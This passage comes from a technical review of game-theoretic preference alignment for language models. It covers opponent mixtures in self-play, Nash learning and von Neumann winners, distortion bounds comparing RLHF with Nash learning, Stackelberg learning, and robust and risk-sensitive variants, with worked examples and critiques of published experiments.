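T = 200 worked best. With T = 2,000 the policy improved less, and with T = 20 it ended up training only against Qwen3-8B, after which the policy's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. The paper attributes this drop to a decline in Qwen3-8B itself, which can't be right because the opponents' responses were generated before training and never changed. A likelier explanation is that Qwen3-8B was a poor opponent to train against alone. As a fixed opponent, it produced a lower AlpacaEval win rate after 500 steps than either of the other two. With T = 200, Qwen3-8B also came to dominate the mixture, at 78%, but the remaining 22% may have prevented a similar drop.

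After 500 steps, the model trained against the mixture had an AlpacaEval win rate of 51.2%, the same as the model trained against Qwen2.5-32B alone. Corrected for length, its win rate was 38.0%, compared with 35.8% for the best of the three models trained against a single member of the mixture. On MT-Bench, it scored slightly below all three. The main advantage of the mixture may be that the developer didn't have to know in advance which opponent would work best.

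In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a pool of models on one another's responses. Two models answer a prompt, and the rest judge them. The matching rule starts with opponents of very different strength, because a lopsided comparison gives a clear winner to learn from, and moves toward evenly matched ones. *Elo-Evolve* keeps opponents close in strength from the start, but it uses a different kind of training. Hahn and colleagues' DPO version trains models to imitate the winning response, whichever model wrote it, so a strong opponent's answer is useful even when the weaker model had no chance of winning. In *Elo-Evolve* the policy learns only from its own wins and losses, so it learns nothing from an opponent that always beats it.

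Stored opponents take much less compute to use for ordinary prompts than for games. An AlphaStar agent had to play a new game each time because its opponent's moves depended on its own. An answer to a prompt doesn't depend on the opposing answer, so a developer can generate each stored opponent's responses once and reuse them, as *Elo-Evolve* does. All the responses in a GRPO group should face the same opponent, as they do in *Elo-Evolve*, because otherwise some would get higher rewards just for facing an easier opponent.

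### Choosing the weights

Suppose the store contains eight checkpoints. The first six all give A, the seventh gives C and the latest gives B. The policy in training also gives B for now. Five weighting rules then lead to different targets:

| Rule | Weight on A, B, C | Best response | Best response if the store keeps one A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75%, 12.5%, 12.5% | C | B |
| Latest only | 0%, 100%, 0% | A | A |
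| Hardest opponents | 92%, 8%, under 1% | C | A |
| Opponents near the policy's level | 79%, 16%, 6% | A | A |
| Equilibrium | 57%, 14%, 29% | all tie | all tie |

The third and fourth rules are from AlphaStar. If x is the policy's win rate against an opponent, the third rule weights that opponent by (1 − x)^p and the fourth by x(1 − x). The table uses p = 2.

#### Equal weights

Weighting opponents equally requires no measurements, but near-copies of one opponent can dominate the average. Adding five copies of A changes the best response from B to C, although it adds no new kind of opponent. Checkpoints saved at regular intervals are often near-copies, especially when training has slowed. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* found that 888 agents from the AlphaStar league fell into a few clusters of similar agents, three of which consisted of weak agents from early in training.

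Weak opponents also make differences between responses harder to detect. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, adding nine opponents that score 0 to the one that scores 5 cuts the gap in win rate between the two responses from 46 percentage points to 6. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 120 comparisons per response instead of 8.

#### Recent opponents

Putting all the weight on the latest policy keeps opponents well matched and adds no overhead, but it brings back the cycling and forgetting of self-play. Using the last few checkpoints helps only if they go back far enough. When a cycle takes 59 updates, checkpoints from the last five updates are practically the same opponent.

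#### Hard or well-matched opponents

Weighting by difficulty gives no weight to opponents that the policy always beats, which removes most of the dilution. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it also preserves rare exploits, which could get too little weight in an equal mixture. Calculating the win rates takes almost no extra computation because training already produces the verdicts. However, near-copies of an opponent still count several times, as the table shows. If the judge is fallible, a stored policy that wins by exploiting the judge will also look like the hardest opponent and get the most weight.

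Very strong opponents waste comparisons too. The x(1 − x) rule avoids this by favoring opponents that the policy beats about half the time, because the reward varies most against them. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

#### Equilibrium weights

Exact copies of an opponent split the equilibrium weight that a single copy would have had. Opponents that are worse than the rest against every stored policy get no weight. Equilibrium weights maximize the worst-case win rate against the stored policies (see the next section).

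Their first drawback is that the win-rate table requires many verdicts. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and judging each pair on 500 prompts in both orders takes 45,000 verdicts. Adding an eleventh policy takes another 10,000.

Equilibrium weights can also concentrate on one opponent, as they did when the store contained only A and C. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), in which language models write game strategies as code, reports that the new strategy then beats that opponent but does badly against the rest of the store. Showing the model the top five opponents instead gave more general strategies. Lanctot and colleagues give every stored policy a minimum weight. In a small poker game, they got closest to equilibrium when they spread 40% of the weight evenly across the stored policies.

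The best weights for training may not be the best for the final mixture. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) let an AI system design the two sets separately. The resulting versions of PSRO were competitive with the best human-designed ones on a set of 18 games.

#### A starting point for language models

No published comparison tests all these rules on a language model. AlphaStar's results suggest starting with about half the comparisons against the latest policy and half against stored opponents, weighted either by x(1 − x), where x is the current policy's win rate against each opponent, or toward the hardest opponents. Before setting the weights, it helps to measure the stored policies' win rates against a few common opponents and keep only one policy from each group whose win rates differ by no more than the noise.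 Giving each remaining opponent a small minimum weight, such as 2%, makes it possible to detect when the policy has started losing to one it used to beat.

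## Maximizing the worst-case win rate

Training against a mixture still leaves the developer to choose the weights. A developer who can't predict which opponents a policy will face can instead look for the policy whose lowest win rate is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \mu)$$

The solution is the equilibrium policy, which the convergent self-play algorithms approach.

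### Writing the problem as a linear program

Because win rate is linear in the opponent distribution, checking each response z in turn is enough to find a policy's worst-case win rate. With v for the lowest win rate, the problem for one prompt becomes

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximize } \; & v \\ \text{subject to } \; & \sum_y \pi(y)\, P(y \text{ beats } z) \ge v \quad \text{for every } z, \\ & \sum_y \pi(y) = 1, \quad \pi(y) \ge 0 \end{aligned}$$

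The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. With 64 candidate responses, the program has 65 variables, and filling in the preference table takes 2,016 pairwise comparisons. Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so developers solve the program for a sample of responses or a set of finished models, or use self-play to approximate the solution.

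### Some policy always wins at least half the time

The proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides may randomize. According to the theorem, the value of such a game doesn't depend on which side commits to its strategy first.

1. Suppose the opponent commits first, to some distribution μ. The policy can copy μ and win exactly half the time, so its best win rate is at least 0.5.
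2. By the minimax theorem, the policy can guarantee the same value when it commits first. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent.
3. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can copy the policy.

The earlier bound on self-play's average policy gives the same result without the minimax theorem. With more updates and smaller steps, the highest win rate of any response against the average policy falls toward 50%. The average policies have a limit point, and no response beats that limiting policy more than half the time.

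Both sides must choose from the same set of policies so that each can copy the other. The minimax argument still holds if a KL limit restricts both sides equally, but the guarantee then covers only opponents within the limit.

### The equilibrium of the running example

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The policy has to win at least half the time against each response:

- Against A: 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.6c ≥ 0.5, which simplifies to c ≥ 2b.
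- Against B: 0.7a + 0.5b + 0.1c ≥ 0.5, which simplifies to a ≥ 2c.
- Against C: 0.4a + 0.9b + 0.5c ≥ 0.5, which simplifies to 4b ≥ a.

Together these inequalities give a ≥ 2c ≥ 4b ≥ a, so a = 2c = 4b. The only solution is a = 4/7, b = 1/7 and c = 2/7, and this policy wins exactly half the time against each response.

In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose B's win rate against C is 40 points above 50%, A's against B is 20 points above, and C's against A is 10 points above. Then A, C and B get probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. B gets the lowest probability even though it has the highest win rate against an even mixture of the three.

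### Maximal lotteries and von Neumann winners

The idea comes from voting theory. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, trace it to Kreweras's (1965) and Fishburn's (1984) work on maximal lotteries, which choose the winner of an election at random with carefully set probabilities. Dudík and colleagues proposed the same solution in 2015, under the name "von Neumann winner", for a learning problem in which a program compares options two at a time.

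Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) note in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the equilibrium policy extends the idea of a Condorcet winner. It always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, and it exists even if there isn't. In 2024 Munos and colleagues applied the equilibrium policy to language models and called the method Nash learning from human feedback, or Nash learning for short.

### A limited opponent set protects only against that set

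Suppose a developer expects only B and C as opponents in the running example. The policy can still give any response. The linear program now has only two win-rate constraints, and its solution gives A 4/7 of the time and B 3/7:

| Opponent | Win rate of the policy made for B and C | Win rate of the full equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| B | 61.4% | 50.0% |
| C | 61.4% | 50.0% |
| A, which the developer left out | 41.4% | 50.0% |

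No policy can guarantee a win rate above 61.4% against B and C, because when the opponent gives B 5/7 of the time and C 2/7 of the time, A and B each win 61.4% of the time and C wins less often. The developer raised the guarantee by 11.4 points only by leaving A, the one response that beats this policy, out of the opponent set.

The guaranteed win rate falls below half when the opponent has responses that the policy can't produce. If the two sides of the game are swapped, so that the policy can give only B or C while the opponent can give all three, the policy can guarantee at most 38.6%. A small model facing a much stronger one has a similar disadvantage, which no training method removes.

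The same limit applies to a mixture that policy-space response oracles compute from stored policies. A published worst-case win rate should therefore come with a list of the opponents it covers.

### How much average utility can each method lose?

The strongest argument for the equilibrium policy comes from *Distortion of AI Alignment*, which examines how well each method serves users who disagree with one another. On its own, winning half of all comparisons may sound like a weak reason to prefer the policy.

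In its model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1. Each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, so a user with utility function u prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function and a larger β makes users more likely to choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the largest value, over all populations, of the ratio between the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means the method might deliver only half the achievable utility.

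| Method | No KL limit | KL limit, responses in each pair drawn independently | KL limit, correlated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β | no upper limit |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The entries are approximations for large β and unlimited comparisons. The exact bound for Nash learning is

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

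If users pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Nash learning then achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

#### Why Nash learning has a bound

The proof compares the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest average utility. Write U(x) for a response's average utility. Although the logistic function is curved, two straight lines bound it closely enough to show that

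$$P(x \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14\, U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac12}{\beta}$$

Averaging both sides over responses x from the Nash policy and y from the best policy gives a left side of at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the best policy. So the best policy's utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals the bound above. The proof doesn't use the distribution of training pairs, so the bound holds however the developer samples them, as long as every pair appears sometimes.

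Some loss of average utility is unavoidable. Suppose 18.7% of users give one response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining users give that response 0 and the others 0.1. That response has an average utility of 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others. But with β = 4.6, every response wins about half the time against every other, so a method that sees only win rates has to guess which one is best. When there are many responses, guessing yields an average utility about 2.3 times lower than the best response's. The paper proves that no method can improve on Nash learning's worst-case bound if each user makes one comparison. If users make several, the same holds for any method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others.

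#### How RLHF can lose much more

The exponential loss needs a KL limit and training data unlike the policy's own responses. In the paper's construction, response c appears in most of the training data, but the starting model almost never gives it. Take β = 4.6 and suppose c is about 99 times as common in the data as a or b:

| Group | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
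| 5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Response b beats c 5.9% of the time, and a beats c 5.0% of the time. Nearly all the comparisons that involve a or b are against c, so the reward model scores b above a. The KL limit keeps the policy from giving c often, so RLHF chooses b, which has about a quarter of a's average utility. Nash learning chooses a because it uses the direct comparison, in which a beats b about 70% of the time.

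At β = 10, RLHF loses a factor of about 500 on a similar population, while Nash learning loses at most a factor of 5. If the developer also pairs some responses mostly with particular opponents, RLHF's loss has no upper limit at any fixed β. Arena fits the same kind of statistical model to its votes and deliberately collects more votes on new and highly ranked models, so the paper warns that Arena's ranking could have this problem.

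These results are worst cases, and they assume that all users have the same β, that a response's utility has a meaningful zero, and that each method can give any distribution of responses to each prompt within its KL limit. RLHF's exponential loss also requires training data that differ greatly from the starting model's responses. When developers collect pairs from the starting model, as they often do, nobody has proved a lower bound for RLHF worse than about β. The results are a good reason to worry about reward models trained on other models' responses, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF usually does badly.

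### The best policy may be random

In the running example, the equilibrium policy gives three different answers to the same prompt. That could be a problem where users expect consistency, such as in medical advice. The policy varies its answers only on prompts without a Condorcet winner, which are probably a minority.

A related objection is that people may not judge a mixture by averaging. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, imagine one self-driving policy built for comfort and another for speed. Sixty percent of people prefer the comfortable one, so it is the von Neumann winner. Yet most people prefer a half-and-half mixture to either, because it does acceptably on both criteria. Bhatia and colleagues instead collect preferences on each criterion separately and look for the policy whose scores come closest to acceptable on all of them.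 In their driving study, such policies did better on overall preferences than the von Neumann winner.

The objection is weaker when a judge sees one response at a time, because the mixture's win rate is then an average by definition. It matters more when a user talks to the same model for weeks and notices how its answers vary.

#### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the need for randomness by having the two players answer in turn. The leader gives a response, and the follower then reads it and writes one meant to beat it. Without KL penalties, the objective is

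$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\min_{z}\, P(y \text{ beats } z)\Big]$$

The minimum is now inside the average because the follower reacts to the response that the leader actually gave, so mixing responses no longer helps the leader. The leader can therefore always give the response with the highest worst-case win rate. In the running example, that response is A, with a worst case of 40%, so a predictable answer lowers the guaranteed win rate by 10 points.

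The follower is also useful after training, because it can revise an answer that a user rejects. In the Condorcet paradox with three equal groups of users, each user might ask for new answers until their favorite appears. Independent samples from the equilibrium policy include the favorite within two answers 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time. The leader and follower raise these figures to 67% and 100%, because each new answer moves one step around the cycle. This is the best case, since real responses rarely form such a neat cycle.

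Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with one set of weights for both roles and a prompt that asks the follower to improve the previous answer. The same preference model supplied the training signal and these test results:

| Policy | Against starting model | Against RLHF | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| Stackelberg leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
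| Stackelberg follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The leader was no better than Nash-MD, so the improvement came from the second answer. The extra attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement, because when Nash-MD revised its own answers, the revisions beat the originals only 49.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the Stackelberg follower's revisions. The follower's revisions also beat Nash-MD's answers 60.0% of the time, although the follower had trained only on its own leader's answers.

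A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the starting model scored 67.5%, the leader 71.7%, and the follower 61.9%. A judge may therefore prefer a revision that no longer follows the user's instructions.

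### Guarantees when users see several answers

If users can choose among several answers, a policy can serve people with different tastes at once. Cai and Zheng count a win when the user likes at least one of k answers as much as the opponent's single answer. They proved that the best possible guarantee is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

A policy that gives k answers can achieve a worst-case win rate of k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 80% for four. The existence proof resembles the earlier one. If the opponent commits first, the policy can draw its k answers from the opponent's distribution. All k + 1 answers then come from the same distribution, so the opponent's is the best at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

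Sampling the ordinary equilibrium policy k times may do much worse than sampling a different policy k times. Suppose 51% of users like only response X and 49% like only response Y. The equilibrium policy always gives X, so an opponent that gives Y wins 49% of the time, however many samples are drawn. If a policy instead gives X and Y equally often, two samples are both wrong for a given user only a quarter of the time, so neither X nor Y beats it more than 13% of the time.

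To find a suitable policy, Cai and Zheng define a game in which each of k + 1 players gives one response. A player wins if the user strictly prefers its response to all the others. If every player uses the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. If that shared policy is an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching, so no outside opponent can win more often than that against k samples from the policy.

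*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* defines a game that rewards average win rates. The ordinary equilibrium policy also solves this game, so solving it doesn't guarantee useful variety.

These results are theoretical, and there is no general proof that self-play finds the equilibrium when k is above 1. The developer also has to know how many answers users will see. If a user sees only one answer, a policy made for k answers guarantees a win rate of 1/(k + 1). For a policy made for four answers, that is 20%, compared with 50% for the ordinary equilibrium.

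### A 50% guarantee can give up larger wins

The guarantee is a minimum, and an equilibrium policy usually wins more than half the time against poor responses. But another policy can beat those responses more often. In the earlier example without a cycle, the equilibrium policy always gives the Condorcet winner A, although B's win rate against the weak response D is 35 points higher. The equilibrium policy is therefore a poor choice if D is a common opponent and A is rare.

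A developer can compromise between the worst case and the most likely opponent by adding a constraint to the linear program. Suppose the most likely opponent in the running example is C, but the developer wants to win at least 45% of the time against any opponent. The best policy gives A 32% of the time, B 39% and C 29%. It wins 45% of the time against A and B and 62.5% against C. This lowers the guaranteed win rate by 5 percentage points and raises the win rate against C by 12.5 points. Always giving B would raise the win rate against C by 40 points but lower the guarantee to 30%.

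A policy can sometimes do better against some opponents without weakening its worst-case guarantee, because a game may have several equilibrium policies with the same guarantee. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* found that, in its small games, these policies did equally well against a best-responding opponent but could differ against a fixed, weaker one. The KL anchor determined which equilibrium training reached, with an average error of 0.007 in the probability used to identify the equilibrium. In one game, however, training ended far from some of the requested equilibria. If the same holds for language models, an anchor that does well against common opponents might improve results against them without weakening the guarantee.

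### The data may not cover the dangerous opponents

A worst-case guarantee needs information about every opponent, including those that rarely appear in stored comparisons. In the running example, C beats A, but if C never appears in the data, A looks like a Condorcet winner because it beats B.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study how much coverage is enough. They assume that the stored responses come from a reference policy π_ref and measure how well those responses cover a policy π by

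$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A policy that always gives a response found in 1% of the data has a coefficient of 100, and learning needs more data as the coefficient rises. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, it is enough for the data to cover the target policy. χPO changes one line of DPO to penalize responses that are rare in the data more heavily, and it performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

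Huang and colleagues proved that with general preferences, it isn't enough for the data to cover the target policy. Under Bradley–Terry, good data on the target determine its score and hence how it ranks against others. General preferences provide no common score, so an opponent missing from the data might still beat the target. A self-play version of χPO has a guarantee under a stronger condition, which still doesn't require the data to cover every policy.

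When the data don't meet that condition, the developer needs new comparisons. Looking for responses that beat the current policy, as in the earlier check on trained policies, is more useful than collecting more pairs like those already stored. The developer could also restrict both players to well-covered responses, but the guarantee then excludes opponents missing from the data.

### The preference estimates may be wrong

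Small errors in the preference table can greatly change the equilibrium policy. In the running example, suppose the estimate of P(C beats A) is 0.51 and the true value is 0.49. The estimated equilibrium gives A 66% of the time, B 2% and C 33%, but the true one always gives A.

However, the win rates change much less. A win rate is an average of table entries, so if every entry is within ε of the truth, the estimated equilibrium wins at least 0.5 − ε against every opponent. In this example, the estimated policy's win rate against A is still 49.3%. Bhatia and colleagues credit Dudík and colleagues with this kind of stability result.

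A guarantee of 0.5 − ε is of little use when some entries could be far off, as with a judge that badly misjudges one kind of response. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, therefore take the worst case over the preference table as well as the opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; P_p(\pi \text{ beats } \mu)$$

They also include KL penalties, omitted here. The set 𝒫 contains every table whose total KL divergence from the estimated one is at most ρ. Because this limit applies to the total over all pairs, an adversary can concentrate its changes on the pairs where they lower the win rate most. In the running example, changing C's 60% win rate over A to a tie requires a divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.09 for A's 70% win rate over B and 0.51 for B's 90% win rate over C. If ρ = 0.1, the adversary could cancel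 either of the first two advantages but not the third.

The exact problem is hard to solve because the adversary chooses the opponent and the preference table together. Ahmed and colleagues replace it with a game between four players. The first chooses the policy, the second chooses the opponent, the third chooses the preference table, and the fourth adjusts a penalty for exceeding the budget. All four update together with a look-ahead method, and the average policy approaches the solution of this game.

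The proof must also allow for the difference between the replacement and the original problem. Unless an extra condition holds, this allowance is at least ρ/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, values from the first experiment below, the allowance is at least 1, so the proof guarantees nothing useful. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments tests the guarantee.

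#### Results of Robust Nash Alignment

The first experiment used 60 cycles of three responses, each with one narrow winning margin and two wide ones. When the training and test budgets were the same, robust training with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 raised the worst-case value, which includes the KL terms, by 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 compared with ordinary Nash training. This closed 91% to 97% of the gap to the best achievable value. But when the test budget was only 0.05, the policy trained with a budget of 0.4 was too cautious and did worse than the ordinary one on all 60 cycles.

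In the second experiment, policies chose among eight continuations of each of 8,000 movie review prompts. Three simulated groups of annotators preferred detailed, short and balanced writing, one each, and the tests varied the groups' shares of the population. In every setting, the robust policy won at least half its comparisons with the ordinary Nash policy under at least 76.6% of the tested population mixes. That percentage could be high even if the robust policy won by very little under each mix.

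The third experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts. Three outside LLM judges compared its summaries with those of a Nash-MD model:

| Budget in training | DeepSeek-R1 judge | Gemma 4 judge | Nemotron 3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Five of the six results favored the robust policy, and none of the judges was used in training. This is good evidence that the policy's gains carry over to new judges. But every result used the same opponent, so the experiment doesn't measure the worst-case win rate over opponents. Neither budget was best for all three judges, so it is hard to recommend a value.

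### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Maximizing the average win rate can hide large losses, while maximizing the worst case may give too much weight to an unlikely opponent. Risk-sensitive games let the developer choose something in between. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace a response's average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to the opposing responses it does badly against. One such measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst share of outcomes. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, it gives these scores in the running example:

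| Outcomes counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.3% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Worst two thirds | 45.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Worst third | 40.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

B has the highest average, but A ranks first once the measure ignores at least the best third of outcomes. Another measure, entropic risk, counts every outcome but gives bad ones more weight.

With a strong enough KL penalty, the game has a single equilibrium that self-play can find while training only one policy. However, the method scores each response separately and then averages the scores, so the result doesn't reflect the protection that comes from mixing responses. Its equilibrium policy may therefore lose more than half the time to some opponent, even without a KL penalty.

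Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on prompts about harmful topics. A response won only if an LLM judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer than the opponent's. The table shows average win rates on the worst eighth of prompts in each group, pooled over eight opponents:

| Training objective | Random prompts | Preference and safety labels conflict | Severe harm | Low-severity harm |
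|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate (IPO) | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic risk, stronger setting | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, worst eighth | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

The stronger entropic setting led in every group, but the CVaR versions did slightly worse than ordinary training on both groups of harmful prompts. Each test has 100 prompts, so the worst eighth contains only about 12. The 10-point gain on random prompts is about as large as the reported spreads of 12.3 and 9.5 points for the two methods. On the worst quarter of prompts, the stronger entropic setting gained 5.0 points on average over the four groups, while the other four risk-sensitive settings gained 0.2 to 2.0.

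The tests also measured a different risk from the one used in training. Training gave more weight to the opponent's most dangerous responses to each prompt, but the table pools the opponents and reports results on the hardest prompts. A policy could do well on this test and still lose badly to one of the eight opponents. A direct test would be to report the risk-sensitive policy's lowest win rate against any single opponent, and then train a new policy to beat it.
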